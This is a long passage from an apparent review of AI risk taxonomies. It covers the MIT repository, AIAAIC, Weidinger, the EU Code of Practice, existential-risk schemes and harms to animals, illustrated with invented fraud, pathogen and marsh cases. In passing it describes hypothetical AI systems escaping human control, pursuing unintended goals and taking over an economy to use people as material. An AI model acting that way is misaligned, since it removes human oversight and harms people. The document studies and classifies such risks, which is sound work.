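Some of the 74 documents sort risks by what brings them about, and others by what they lead to. Slattery and colleagues found that they could not merge the two kinds into one list, so they coded causes separately. Their starting point was a 2016 taxonomy by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, which describes eight pathways to dangerous AI. They reduced it to three questions:

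- **Entity:** does the risk come from a decision or action by a human, by an AI system, or by neither alone?
- **Intent:** is it an expected result of pursuing a goal, an unexpected one, or does the source not specify?
- **Timing:** does it occur before the system is deployed, afterwards, or both?

Each question has three possible answers, so there are 27 combinations. The most common, at 18% of risks, is a human acting intentionally after deployment. An AI system causing harm unintentionally after deployment accounts for 14%.

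The causal codes are useful because two harms in the same domain may need different remedies. Suppose a chatbot repeats a woman's home address, which it memorised from its training data. The domain is privacy, and the causal code is AI, unintentional, post-deployment. If a stalker extracts the same address with carefully written prompts, the domain is the same but the code is human, intentional, post-deployment. Removing addresses from the training data would prevent both harms, while watching for suspicious prompts would help only with the stalker.

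Like the rest of the repository, these codes follow each source's description of a risk, which may differ from the actual cause. For the concentration of power, 35% of entries describe the risk as intentional, 33% as unintentional and the rest as neither, so sources differ on whether it is deliberate. Slattery and colleagues also acknowledge that many risks arise from people and AI systems together, and that developers often retrain a model after deploying it, which blurs the line between risks before and after deployment.

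The hospital model that misranks heart attacks is hard to classify because two codes are correct. It ranked a patient too low by mistake after the hospital started using it, which fits "AI, unintentional, post-deployment". But its supplier had earlier trained it on records full of doctors' misdiagnoses, which fits "human, unintentional, pre-deployment". The two codes describe different points in the same chain of events.

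### Three other ways to sort

**Weidinger and colleagues' risk areas.** *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (2022), by researchers mostly at DeepMind, has six areas:

- discrimination, hate speech and exclusion
- information hazards, such as leaks of private data
- misinformation
- malicious uses
- human-computer interaction
- environmental and socioeconomic harms.

The paper lists 20 risks in these areas, ten as observed and ten as anticipated. In 2022, fraud, help with writing malicious code and overreliance on chatbots were still classed as anticipated. These labels soon became outdated. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) found that by January 2025 malicious use and misinformation made up the largest share of cases in the AI Incident Database.

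The areas themselves have lasted much better. Kennedy and Vargas Campos (2024), in *Vernacularizing Taxonomies of Harm is Essential for Operationalizing Holistic AI Safety*, find that taxonomies of AI harm roughly agree on the same six, plus harms to human systems and institutions. Later taxonomies often start from Weidinger and colleagues' areas, as the MIT repository did, so this agreement is weaker evidence for the structure than if each had reached it independently.

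**The AIAAIC taxonomy.** AIAAIC runs a public repository of incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation. For this repository, Abercrombie and colleagues sort by the damage done and deliberately leave out its causes. They have nine harm types:

- autonomy
- physical
- psychological
- reputational
- financial and business
- human rights and civil liberties
- societal and cultural
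- political and economic
- environmental.

The nine types contain 69 specific harms, such as bodily injury, defamation and loss of the right to due process. Annotators can assign an incident as many of these harms as apply, and they mark each one as actual or potential. A harm is actual if the published reports explicitly state that it occurred, and potential if they only suggest that it is reasonably likely.

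In *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2023), Shelby and colleagues reviewed 172 papers and identified five categories of harm. "Sociotechnical" means that the harm comes from a technology together with the society that uses it. Representational harms demean or stereotype a group. Allocative harms deprive people of money or opportunities. Quality-of-service harms occur when a system works worse for some people than for others, such as when speech recognition fails on certain accents. Interpersonal harms damage relations between people, and social system harms affect institutions, culture or politics.

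The first three of these categories mostly concern unequal treatment, which the MIT repository puts in a single domain. Shelby and colleagues' scheme is therefore well suited to auditing a hiring model, but it would be a poor tool for a police unit that has to separate fraud from hacking and blackmail.

### One fraud under each scheme

In an invented case, criminals copy a few seconds of a young man's voice from a video he posted online and clone it with a program. They phone his 81-year-old grandmother and use the cloned voice to say that he has had a car accident and needs $9,000 for a lawyer, and to beg her not to tell his parents. She sends the money. In the following months she sleeps badly and stops answering the phone, even when her family calls.

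| Scheme | Classification |
|---|---|
| MIT domains | Malicious actors and misuse: fraud, scams and targeted manipulation |
| MIT causal taxonomy | Human, intentional, post-deployment |
| Weidinger and colleagues | Malicious uses: facilitating fraud, scams and targeted manipulation |
| AIAAIC | Impersonation or identity theft (the grandson); financial loss, anxiety and isolation (the grandmother) |
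| Shelby and colleagues | Probably interpersonal; perhaps also allocative, because of the lost money |

The MIT domains and Weidinger and colleagues' areas classify the case almost identically because one is based on the other. Both describe what the criminals did, while the AIAAIC labels describe what the victims lost. The AIAAIC labels also include a second victim, the grandson, who doesn't appear in the other two classifications.

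Suppose there are no criminals, and the grandmother loses the $9,000 because a chatbot mistakenly recommends a worthless investment. The case moves to misinformation in the MIT repository, because nobody meant to deceive her, but its main label in the AIAAIC taxonomy is still financial loss. Suppose instead that there are criminals, but they use the cloned voice to make a humiliating recording of the grandson. The AIAAIC labels change to defamation and harassment, while the best MIT subdomain is still fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, which includes humiliating fakes.

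The better scheme depends on who will act on the result. A company that sells voice-cloning software needs to know how the criminals worked, because it could require proof of consent before anyone clones a voice. A charity that supports older victims of crime needs to know that the grandmother is isolated and frightened, which it can't learn from the word "fraud" alone.

The MIT classification is also less certain than the table suggests. In their longer descriptions, Slattery and colleagues put impersonating a trusted contact for money under fraud, but they mention phishing with "the cloned voice of a loved one" under disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale. Fraud is the better choice for one call to one woman, because that is not "at scale". If the gang had called 100,000 people, a coder could reasonably pick either.

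### Overlapping domains

Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that their domains are not mutually exclusive. They give the example of AI-generated disinformation, which could go under misinformation or under malicious actors. The difference is supposed to be intent, with misinformation being accidental and disinformation deliberate. A coder can apply that distinction to a false article whose author is known, but has to guess the intent behind an anonymous article that thousands of people have shared in good faith.

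Other boundaries depend on which part of a case the coder thinks is most important. A man who takes a dangerous dose of medicine on a chatbot's advice has received false information, but he has also relied too much on the chatbot. The hospital's model belongs under unequal performance because it performs worse for women, but also under lack of capability because it fails at the task the hospital bought it for. An autonomous weapon that fires on the wrong village could be classified as weapon use or poor robustness. Slattery and colleagues generally treat such weapons as misuse because humans decide to deploy them, although they accept that the weapons can also fail in unintended ways.

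Sorting harms by the type of damage can still place one event in two domains. The AIAAIC taxonomy lists "livelihood loss" under financial harms and "job loss" under societal ones. A translator whose agency replaces her with software has suffered the first, and her case is also an instance of the second. Abercrombie and colleagues intend such pairs to separate harm to a person from harm to a community. This distinction is sensible, but annotators still have to decide how many translators must lose their jobs before the harm counts as harm to a community.

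### Causes beside effects

The repository has a separate taxonomy for causes, but its domains still mix hazards with harms. For example, a company racing a rival might release a hospital chatbot after too little testing (competitive dynamics), with no regulator checking it (governance failure). A patient's violent former husband could then exploit a flaw in the chatbot (security vulnerabilities), obtain her address (loss of privacy), go there and break her arm. These four subdomains describe the steps that led to the injury but not the injury itself.

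About 38% of the coded risks fall in subdomains named after a source of harm: security vulnerabilities, competitive dynamics, governance failure, and everything in the last domain except AI welfare. That last domain includes both ordinary software failures and extinction scenarios in which an AI system escapes human control. The domain percentages therefore don't show how much attention authors give to people's injuries and losses.

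Listing security flaws alongside types of damage has some practical use. Developers can act on a flaw before it hurts anyone, and a list of damage alone would give them little help in finding it.

### One label or several

When a risk fitted several domains, Slattery and colleagues assigned it only to the most relevant one. Each coded risk therefore counts once and the shares add up to 100%, but any secondary harm isn't recorded. The grandmother's case, for example, would be classified only as fraud, so someone searching the records for privacy violations wouldn't learn that the criminals took her grandson's voice without his consent.

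The loss affects some harms more than others. Coders will tend to choose the most obvious harm, which is often the one that involves a crime or money. Anxiety, isolation and loss of trust usually accompany other harms, so they are likely to be passed over repeatedly. A database of 100 such frauds could have no entry for psychological harm even if 60 of the victims were grandmothers who no longer answered the phone.

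Annotators using the AIAAIC taxonomy would record those 60 cases, but the label totals are easy to misread. If each of the 100 frauds gets one label for impersonation and one for financial loss, and 60 also get one for anxiety, there are 260 labels. Anxiety makes up 23% of the labels, even though it affected 60% of the grandmothers. Anyone reporting results from multiple labels should therefore divide each label's count by the number of incidents.

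Allowing multiple labels also makes the result depend on how thorough each annotator is. One might record only the lost money, while another adds the grandson's stolen identity, the strain on the family and a possible loss of public confidence in phone calls. A reasonable compromise is to name one main harm, list the others separately, and require evidence in the reports for each.

### Harms that fit nowhere

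The MIT repository has no domain for physical injury. If a warehouse robot crushes a worker, the best match is "lack of capability or robustness", which would also apply if the robot had only dropped a box. The AIAAIC taxonomy has categories for injury and death, but because it covers harms and not their causes, it has no category for a security flaw that nobody has exploited yet.

Some entries are too broad to code by cause. Slattery and colleagues give the example of "damage to political and economic institutions". This could refer to a rigged election, a bank failure or a slow decline in trust, which would each have a different cause.

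A category of harm can also mean something different in a particular sector. Kennedy and Vargas Campos use the example of schools. Teachers watch pupils more closely than most adults would accept and share information with parents, but a good classroom also lets pupils make mistakes without people outside it finding out. Suppose an AI tutor sends a boy's wrong answers to his parents every evening. An adult whose employer did something similar could fairly call it a loss of privacy. At school it might be normal reporting, or it might make the boy afraid to try anything difficult, and the general definition of privacy isn't enough to tell which.

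Kennedy and Vargas Campos want the people in each sector to adapt the categories themselves, rather than have specialists translate a general taxonomy for them. They call this "vernacularization". Slattery and colleagues go less far, suggesting that people working in a narrow field such as medical diagnosis may be better off with a taxonomy made for it. Local categories make it hard to compare a school's records with a hospital's. Keeping the general domain and adding local subcategories under it would avoid most of this problem.

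### Do coders agree?

For domains to be meaningful, different people should put the same harm in the same domain. There is little evidence on whether they do.

A single reviewer coded each risk in the MIT repository and discussed it with the team where necessary. Slattery and colleagues have not formally studied whether independent users can reliably sort risks into the domains. The high agreement figures they report, including 21 of 23 records (91%) in a trial before the main screening, are for decisions about which papers to include.

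In the closest thing to a test, Rao and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o sort the repository's risks into the seven domains and compared the results with the human codes. The model's choice of domain matched the human one 83% of the time. Its macro-averaged F1 score was 81%. This score reflects both the risks wrongly put in a domain and those missed, and it gives all seven domains equal weight regardless of size.

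Many of the disagreements seem to involve risks that fit more than one domain. In one entry, AI-generated content can spread false information, discrimination and privacy leaks. The human coder labelled it discrimination and the model labelled it misinformation, and it is hard to call either label wrong. Where the two disagreed, the model's most common labels were malicious actors (32 risks), misinformation (26) and AI system safety (22).

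Rao and colleagues later used the model to classify a separate collection of risks that developers had described, reviewed all the results by hand, and found less than 1% misclassified. The result was probably so much better because reviewing is more lenient than coding. A reviewer who sees "misinformation" beside an ambiguous entry will probably accept it, even if she would have chosen discrimination herself. The 83% figure is therefore more informative, though it measures agreement between a machine and one person, not between two people.

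Abercrombie and colleagues tested their taxonomy with people. In nine rounds between February and April 2024, members of their working group made over 1,000 annotations on 39 incidents, and changed definitions where they disagreed. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

Here D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement that chance would produce. Alpha is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. Suppose two volunteers give one label each to 100 incidents and disagree on 20. If chance would have made them disagree on 80, alpha is 0.75. If nearly all the incidents were frauds, chance might produce only 25 disagreements, and alpha falls to 0.2. The volunteers agreed on 80% of the incidents in both cases, but in the second they might have agreed on 75% by chance, without reading the reports.

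The paper's main text gives no value for alpha, so it is unclear how much the nine rounds helped. The volunteers had also helped write the definitions, and Abercrombie and colleagues note that nobody outside the group had tested the taxonomy yet. People who spent months discussing what "dignity loss" means will presumably apply it more consistently than a journalist who is new to the term.

The 83% also calls for caution because it measures agreement only on the seven domains. Two coders would count as agreeing if one filed the call to the grandmother under fraud and the other filed it under influence at scale, because both subdomains belong to the malicious actors domain. Slattery and colleagues recommend that coders from outside their team test the taxonomies. Such a test would be most useful if the coders worked independently on the same sample and chose among all 24 subdomains.

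## Where taxonomies place existential risk

None of the seven MIT domains is called "extinction". Some other taxonomies have a category for existential risk, some treat it as the worst level that any harm can reach, and some cover only existential risk. The choice affects how easily people can find existential risks in a collection, and whether a disaster changes category just because more people die.

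### A category beside the others

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, studied which AI risks journalists write about. They collected links to English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024, kept those from national news outlets, and managed to download 42,853 articles from 27 countries. They then used the language model GPT-4o to pick out the articles that described an effect of AI and to summarise each negative effect in one sentence, which produced 47,731 summaries from 16,312 articles.

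Two of the researchers then sorted a random sample of 1,060 summaries by hand. They started from a taxonomy that others had derived from eight government and 16 company policies, which had no categories for existential risk, environmental harm or overreliance on AI. When a summary fitted no existing category, they added one, creating 16 in total. They merged ten of these into broader groups and proposed keeping the other six separate. One of the six was existential risks, defined as the possible extinction of humanity or collapse of civilisation because of AI.

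GPT-4o then gave every summary in the collection exactly one label. It labelled 1,647 of them (about 3.5%) existential. The share of articles with at least one such summary was higher, at 7.2%, because articles averaged almost three summaries each. Right-leaning outlets raised existential risks in 9.1% of their articles and left-leaning ones in 6.8%.

The 3.5% is approximate. In the hand-sorted sample, GPT-4o found 36 of the 38 existential summaries but wrongly added about 12 others. If it made mistakes at the same rates in the whole collection, the true number would be closer to 1,300 than 1,647. The instructions that Allaham and colleagues print also mistakenly give the existential label the definition of another category, about unequal access to AI. The model still found nearly all the right summaries, so it presumably relied on the label's name, unless the error is only in the printed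 copy.

A separate category for existential risk makes it easy to compare how much attention the risk gets in different countries or newspapers. It also suits news articles, because a journalist may report a warning that AI could wipe out humanity without explaining how. Such a warning doesn't fit well in a taxonomy that sorts risks by cause.

### The top of a scale

Grey and Segerie classify each risk twice, once by cause and once by severity. They have three main causes:

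- misuse, where people deliberately use AI to do harm
- misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals that its makers did not want
- systemic risks, which come from building AI into the economy and society without anyone intending the result.

The three severity levels are individual and local, catastrophic, and existential. Using a cloned voice to defraud one person and engineering a plague that kills everyone are both misuse, at opposite ends of the scale.

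Classifying risks by both cause and severity helps people decide where to intervene and how urgently. Grey and Segerie also give a reason for treating the highest severity level differently. People can learn from a local disaster and install better safeguards afterwards, but they could not do so after an existential one, so only prevention helps.

The scale has a gap in the middle, though. Grey and Segerie write that individual and local risks harm up to hundreds of thousands of people, while catastrophic risks start at about a tenth of the world's population. They also write that catastrophic risks affect "millions to billions of people". A cyberattack that ruined five million people would fit that description but fall far below the 10% threshold.

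Scales also differ in whether their levels overlap. Grey and Segerie define a catastrophe as something humanity can recover from, so an outcome can't be both catastrophic and existential. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) defines catastrophic risk as widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths, and treats existential risk as a subset of it. Counts of "catastrophic" risks from different taxonomies therefore may not be comparable, since only some include extinction.

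### No place of its own

Domain taxonomies like MIT's spread existential risks over categories that also contain much smaller harms. A pathogen that kills everyone belongs in the category for weapons and mass harm, an AI system that seizes power belongs in the one for AI pursuing its own goals, and a permanent dictatorship probably belongs in the one for concentrated power. Anyone who wants a list of the existential risks has to read the entries one by one.

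Classifying risks by cause spares coders from guessing how bad the harm could get. Two people who disagree about whether any engineered disease could kill everyone can still agree to classify engineered diseases as weapons. Prevention also often depends more on the cause of a harm than on its size.

Chin takes this approach even within catastrophic risk, describing six broad types of risk with seven dimensions, none of which is the number of victims:

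| Dimension | What the classifier asks |
|---|---|
| Intent | Does anyone mean to do harm? |
| Competency | Does the harm come from what the model can do, or from its failures? |
| Entity | Does the risk come from humans, AI or both? |
| Polarity | Does one AI agent cause the harm, or do several agents interact? |
| Linearity | Does one step lead to the next, or do feedback loops make things worse? |
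| Reach | Does the harm stay with those directly involved, or spread to others? |
| Order | Is the harm a direct effect, or a consequence of an earlier one? |

The answers point to countermeasures. For intentional harm, Chin's recommendations include checking customers' identities and securing the model against theft and tampering. These measures could stop both someone who wants to poison one office and someone who wants to kill everyone.

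A taxonomy that doesn't classify risks by size still requires judgement. Chin classifies chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as "internalized", meaning the harm mostly stays with the people directly involved. This description fits a plague poorly, since almost all of its victims would be bystanders.

### Only the end of humanity

Some taxonomies avoid the problem by leaving out non-existential risks. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies only "omnicides", events that kill all or almost all humans. Critch and Tsimerman wrote it for people who ask how AI might cause human extinction.

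The classifier first checks whether the event resulted from an intent to kill. If not, the omnicide is unintentional. If so, the classifier checks whether the intent belonged to a state, an institution such as a company, individuals, or an AI system, in that order, and stops at the first match. If a government and an AI system both intended to kill, the event would therefore count as an omnicide by a state. The AI category contains only cases where no human shared the intent, so counting its cases would understate how often AI systems intended to kill.

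Critch and Tsimerman illustrate each of the five categories with a story:

- **Unintentional:** robots come to dominate the economy and politics, solar panels replace farms because they are more profitable, and most people starve.
- **States:** governments program drone fleets to retaliate automatically when an enemy crosses a border, and each counterattack triggers a bigger one.
- **Institutions:** a robotics company at war with governments releases deadly pathogens, hoping to use its private vaccine as a bargaining chip.
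- **Individuals:** terrorists rehearse a worldwide attack in a simulated world until they have removed its weak points.
- **AI:** AI systems that run companies take over, build an economy that doesn't need humans, and use people as fuel and building material.

Critch and Tsimerman count an event as intentional even if somebody means to kill only some people and almost everyone dies as a result. They compare this to a legal rule for murders that kill bystanders. The starvation story is labeled unintentional, even though machines deliberately kill some of the protesters. The label presumably still applies because most of the victims die from the loss of farming.

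Critch and Tsimerman can go into this much detail because they cover only omnicide, and they argue that the different categories call for different preventive measures. They leave out extinction through infertility or falling birth rates, and say that omitting other ethical problems is not a judgement on their importance. Omnicide is also narrower than existential risk, since it does not include a permanent dictatorship that keeps people alive.

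The main disadvantage is that the taxonomy excludes smaller disasters of the same kind. If terrorists tried the simulated-world method and killed 10,000 people, investigators would learn a lot about how a larger attack might work, but the taxonomy would leave out the event.

### Two policy documents

Neither of two important policy documents on general-purpose AI has a category for existential risk, although both cover risks that could be existential.

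More than 100 independent experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), including people nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. They group risks by origin:

| Group | Risks covered |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | Criminal content such as scams and fake sexual images; manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical weapons |
| Malfunctions | Unreliable systems; loss of control |
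| Systemic risks | Effects on jobs; effects on human autonomy |

The possible existential risks are spread across these groups. The "malfunctions" group includes both chatbots that make up facts and loss of control, which the experts describe as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. They concluded from evidence published before December 2025 that current systems were not capable enough to cause loss of control, while reliability failures were already happening. A reader who sees only the group's name could easily miss how much these two risks differ in size and in the evidence for them.

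Still, grouping risks by origin has a practical advantage for an international report, because governments can discuss how to keep AI from helping people make biological weapons without first agreeing on whether such a weapon could end humanity.

Companies can use the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security applies only to models with "systemic risk". The Act uses this term for risks that are specific to the most capable general-purpose models, have a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. In the *International AI Safety Report*, systemic risks are those that result from the widespread use of AI across society. AI-assisted biological weapons are therefore a systemic risk under the Act but a malicious-use risk in the international report.

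A company following the Code identifies systemic risks in two ways. It must always include four specified risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

The company must also look for other systemic risks. It lists possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, then examines their nature and sources to decide which are systemic. For each systemic risk it finds, it works out scenarios, estimates the risk and decides whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, the company adds safeguards and assesses the risk again.

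This procedure does not require a company to separate existential risks from other risks. Irreversibility is one of six "contributing" characteristics that help a company judge a risk, but a risk can be systemic without it. The European Commission's wording also covers both permanent changes and changes that take extraordinary effort to repair, so it groups existential and non-existential harms together. Lawmakers also had much smaller harms in mind. A recital in the explanatory introduction to the EU AI Act mentions chain reactions that could affect "up to an entire city".

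Severity matters later in the procedure, because companies must define tiers of systemic risk and describe the safeguards each tier would need. A company could make extinction its top tier, but the Code doesn't require this.

### One disease, three death tolls

Suppose a terrorist group uses an AI model to help create a pathogen and releases it in a large city. In one version, doctors isolate the first patients quickly and 200 people die. In another, the disease spreads abroad and kills two million. In a third, it kills everyone.

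| Scheme | 200 deaths | Two million deaths | Everyone dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allaham and colleagues | Content safety (violence and extremism) | Content safety (violence and extremism) | Existential risks |
| Grey and Segerie | Misuse, local | Misuse, level unclear | Misuse, existential |
| MIT domains | Weapons and mass harm | Weapons and mass harm | Weapons and mass harm |
| Critch and Tsimerman | Not covered | Not covered | Intentional omnicide by individuals |
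| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Malicious use | Malicious use | Malicious use |
| EU Code of Practice | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear |

Only the news study's taxonomy changes the attack's category with the death toll. Grey and Segerie's taxonomy keeps the same category but raises the level, and Critch and Tsimerman's covers the attack only if almost everyone dies. The MIT domains and the two policy documents put all three versions of the attack in the same category.

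Grey and Segerie's scale has a gap in the middle, so it is unclear which level applies to a disease that kills two million people, unless it also makes at least a tenth of humanity ill.

The classifications change in a different way when the cause varies instead of the death toll. Suppose the same pathogen is released not by terrorists but by accident, when a laboratory follows a model's mistaken safety advice. In the international report, the case moves from malicious use to malfunctions, because misleading advice is a failure of reliability. If everyone died, Critch and Tsimerman would call it an unintentional omnicide. Grey and Segerie have no obvious category for it, because nobody misused the model, it was not pursuing goals of its own, and they treat accidents as something that makes other risks worse. The EU category probably stays the same because it includes accidents as well as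 attacks.

The news study's taxonomy still classifies the laboratory escape that kills everyone as an existential risk, along with the terrorist attack. A reader couldn't tell from the label whether to look for terrorists or improve laboratory safety.

### Why "existential" is not a kind of harm

The news study's taxonomy changes the existential risk category because "existential" describes the size of an outcome, while most of the other categories describe a kind of harm or hazard. An existential outcome also has a cause, and if each risk could have only one label, labelling it "existential" would leave that cause unrecorded.

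The same happens to the 1,647 existential summaries. Allaham and colleagues describe some in which AI systems escape control and cause wars or the use of nuclear weapons, and others that simply predict the end of the human race. The published totals don't show how many are of each kind. If coders file the worst cases under "existential" and only the milder ones under violence and extremism, weapons also look like a smaller concern than they are.

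Allaham and colleagues also place the misalignment of AI systems, which is a hazard, in the "existential" category, so the category is not purely about the size of the harm. A story about an AI system that works against its users' interests might therefore be classified as "existential" even if nobody expects more than a local accident.

Classifying a risk in advance is also difficult because nobody yet knows how many people it will kill. Suppose experts believe that a planned attack has a 90% chance of killing about 200 people, a 9.9% chance of killing two million and a 0.1% chance of killing everyone. Even if two coders accept these probabilities, one who goes by the most likely outcome would choose content safety, and one who goes by the worst would choose existential risk. They could record all three outcomes and their probabilities on a separate severity scale.

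The best argument for the separate category is that extinction differs in kind from other harms because it destroys humanity's future and leaves nobody to learn from the mistake. That is a good reason to give existential risk its own level and make it easy to search for, but not to list it beside privacy or environmental damage, since an environmental disaster could itself be existential.

Recording the kind of harm separately from its size, as Grey and Segerie do with causes and severity, would easily fix the problem. The news study could then still report how many summaries mention existential risk, and how many of those concern weapons, war or loss of control. The coder could enter "unspecified" as the kind when a warning gives no mechanism. The severity levels would need to have no gaps between them, so that a disease that kills two million people has a level as well as a category.

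## Counting harms to animals, plants and ecosystems

A harm's category and severity level don't show who suffered it. Most taxonomies are written on the assumption that it was a person. When an animal dies or a marsh dries out, whoever classifies the harm has to decide whose loss to record, and there may be several losses.

Suppose an AI system that controls a mining company's pumps drains a marsh. Over two weeks, 3,000 voles starve. Their species lives nowhere else. The marsh also filtered the water for a village downstream, so the villagers now have to buy bottled water. Someone classifying this event has three separate grounds for counting it as a harm: the voles' suffering, the loss to their species, and the villagers' loss of clean water.

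| Ground | Loss at the marsh | A case where only this ground applies |
|---|---|---|
| The animals' own welfare | 3,000 voles starve | Hens live in pain in a profitable automated shed |
| The value of species and ecosystems | A species and its marsh disappear | A rare moss dies out on an uninhabited island |
| The loss to people who depend on them | The villagers lose their water | A faulty irrigation system kills a farmer's wheat |

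Many taxonomies would record the harm to the marsh as one entry under "environment". The OECD's definition of an incident has a single item for harm to property, communities or the environment, the AIAAIC taxonomy has one environmental type, and the MIT repository has one subdomain for environmental harm. A reader couldn't tell from any of these labels which of the three losses occurred. If the mining company later paid for a new well, somebody could mark the whole entry as repaired, even though the voles are extinct.

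The grounds can also conflict. Coghlan and Parker (2023), in *Harm to Nonhuman Animals from AI*, describe smart traps that recognise feral animals and capture them or spray them with poison to protect endangered species. If such traps killed 500 feral cats and saved a colony of rare birds, they would benefit a species but harm 500 individual animals. Someone using a taxonomy with only one environmental entry would probably record the benefit and leave out the harm to the cats.

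Usually only the second and third grounds apply to plants, because few people think that a plant can suffer. All three may apply to animals, so it is safest to make one entry for each ground and name the victim in each. The entries can stay separate even if nobody agrees on how to weigh harm to an animal against harm to a person.

### Five kinds of harm to animals

In their framework for harms to animals, Coghlan and Parker define harm as a setback to an animal's interests. They apply the term to individual animals rather than species. A species can die out because its members breed too little, even if none of them is hurt, and factory farming hurts animals whose species aren't endangered. Coghlan and Parker's examples concern sentient animals, which can have experiences such as pain and pleasure.

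They adapted their five categories from David Fraser, an animal welfare scientist who had classified the ways people harm animals.

| Kind of harm | How it happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional, illegal or condemned | People build AI to harm animals, or abuse AI that has another purpose | Poachers try to hack tracking data on protected Bengal tigers |
| Intentional, legal or accepted | AI makes an accepted practice more efficient | Sensors and automatic controls let a farm confine its animals more closely |
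| Unintentional, direct | AI hurts animals while doing its main job | Self-driving cars hit small animals that nobody programmed them to avoid |
| Unintentional, indirect | AI changes society or nature in a way that later hurts animals | Energy use and electronic waste from AI destroy habitats |
| Foregone benefits | People fail to build or use AI that would help animals | Drug companies neglect AI for veterinary medicine because other areas pay better |

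The two main causes of direct unintentional harm are neglect and mistakes in operation. In a case of neglect, Volvo trained its self-driving technology in the northern hemisphere, and when the company tested it in Australia, it couldn't interpret the hopping of kangaroos. A mistake in operation might occur on a farm, where an opaque system could give cattle too much medicine and the farmer might not notice until the cattle fell ill.

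Indirect harm comes in three forms. Material harm includes the damage that mining, power generation and waste do to habitats. Harm from estrangement occurs when machines replace the people who look after animals. A farmer who relies on sensors may no longer notice that a cow is behaving oddly, and animals that rarely see people may be more frightened when someone comes. Epistemic harm changes how people think about animals. If an image search for "pig farm" mostly returned pigs in green fields, people would have less reason to object to the way most pigs live.

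The categories help identify who could prevent a harm. Coghlan and Parker suggest that cruelty laws might deal with intentional harm and design standards with direct unintentional harm. To address indirect harm, governments may need new ways to monitor it, and people may have to ask whether some systems should exist at all.

Some boundaries between categories are hard to apply. Coghlan and Parker place cars that ignore small animals under accepted intentional harm if the maker puts speed or efficiency first, and under unintentional harm if nobody thought about the animals. The harm looks the same in both cases, so a classifier would need the maker's design documents to tell them apart, and a news report is unlikely to contain them. Videos of animal cruelty that spread through recommendation systems are listed under indirect harm in the summary of the framework but under direct harm in the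 discussion. Coghlan and Parker report no test of whether different people would classify the same cases alike.

Whether a harm is illegal can be just as unclear. In 2015, scientists in Western Australia were tracking a great white shark for conservation research. The state government used their data to locate the shark near a beach and ordered it killed. National law listed the species as endangered, but state policy allowed such orders. Coghlan and Parker place the case under illegal or condemned harm, but call the government's purpose only arguably illegal and illegitimate.

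People can also disagree about whether an animal has suffered harm. Suppose an AI system keeps pigs in small pens, treats every illness early and gives them plenty of food they enjoy. Someone who measures welfare by pleasure and pain may think the pigs are doing well. Someone who thinks a good life also includes play, company and some control over one's surroundings will think the system has harmed them. If the pens also caused pain, both would object. Coghlan and Parker hope such practical agreement will be common, and their framework doesn't depend on either theory.

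People probably agree less about whether death harms an animal than about whether pain does. Some philosophers deny that a painless death harms an animal, perhaps because most animals have no plans for the future that death could frustrate. Others consider death a severe harm because it takes away all the good experiences the animal would have had. Someone classifying harms can avoid taking sides by recording pain and death separately.

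### Should benefits count too?

The philosopher Leonie Bossert objected that "do no harm" is too narrow. *Helping and not Harming Animals with AI* (Coghlan and Parker, 2024) reports that she proposed adding benefits to the framework, because a focus on harm might "perpetuate a rather reductionist perspective on nonhuman animals". An animal can be free of pain and still have a poor life. Coghlan and Parker's category of foregone benefits doesn't fully address her objection, since it mostly concerns AI that would prevent harms people already cause, such as those from testing drugs on animals.

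Coghlan and Parker agree that a framework for benefits would be valuable, and that people may sometimes have a duty to provide them. They deny that their own framework has to be reductionist, because their definition of harm includes missing out on play, company and other good things. They also give three reasons for keeping a separate account of harms:

- A technology company may have no duty to help animals, but it normally has a duty not to make their lives worse.
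- AI regulation increasingly relies on risk assessments, which ask companies to look for harms.
- Companies already tend to exaggerate how much good AI will do, so too much attention to benefits could encourage them to expand its use without checking for damage.

They acknowledge that some moral theorists, such as utilitarians, would question the first reason, because in their view failing to help can be as bad as doing harm.

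The best reason for a classifier to record benefits and harms separately is that a net score can hide both. Suppose a farmer installs cameras that detect disease in his 20,000 hens, and each year 600 of them avoid a painful death. Because the hens are healthier, he fits another 5,000 into the same shed, and every hen has less room. A net score would combine relief for 600 hens with crowding for 25,000, and a reader couldn't tell what had happened to either group. Bossert is right that the record should include the 600 hens, and it can list them in a separate entry.

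Forgone benefits are harder to record, because they have no date and often no identifiable victim. A list of them would also be endless, since people could always have built another useful tool. These cases belong in a collection of possible risks rather than an incident database, with evidence that somebody could realistically have built the tool and chose not to.

### HARM66+

*In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) presents HARM66+, a taxonomy meant to cover every kind of victim. It has more than 66 types of harm in 11 categories. Six categories contain "endo-human" harms, which affect individual people, and the other five contain "exo-human" harms, which affect everything else.

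"Exo-human" is much broader than "non-human" in the ordinary sense. It covers environmental harm, but also digital, infrastructure, economic and social harms such as fraud, unfair trade and political oppression. Only one of the 39 exo-human types in the published list is harm to animals, so we would learn almost nothing about animals from a finding that most AI incidents caused exo-human harm.

Khan and Prithula list animals, plants and ecosystems as separate types within their environmental category. A coder could therefore record harm to voles and harm to a marsh separately, which a single environmental label wouldn't allow. But the taxonomy puts high carbon emissions and electronic waste under digital and technological harm, so a count of the environmental category alone could miss much of the damage from data centres.

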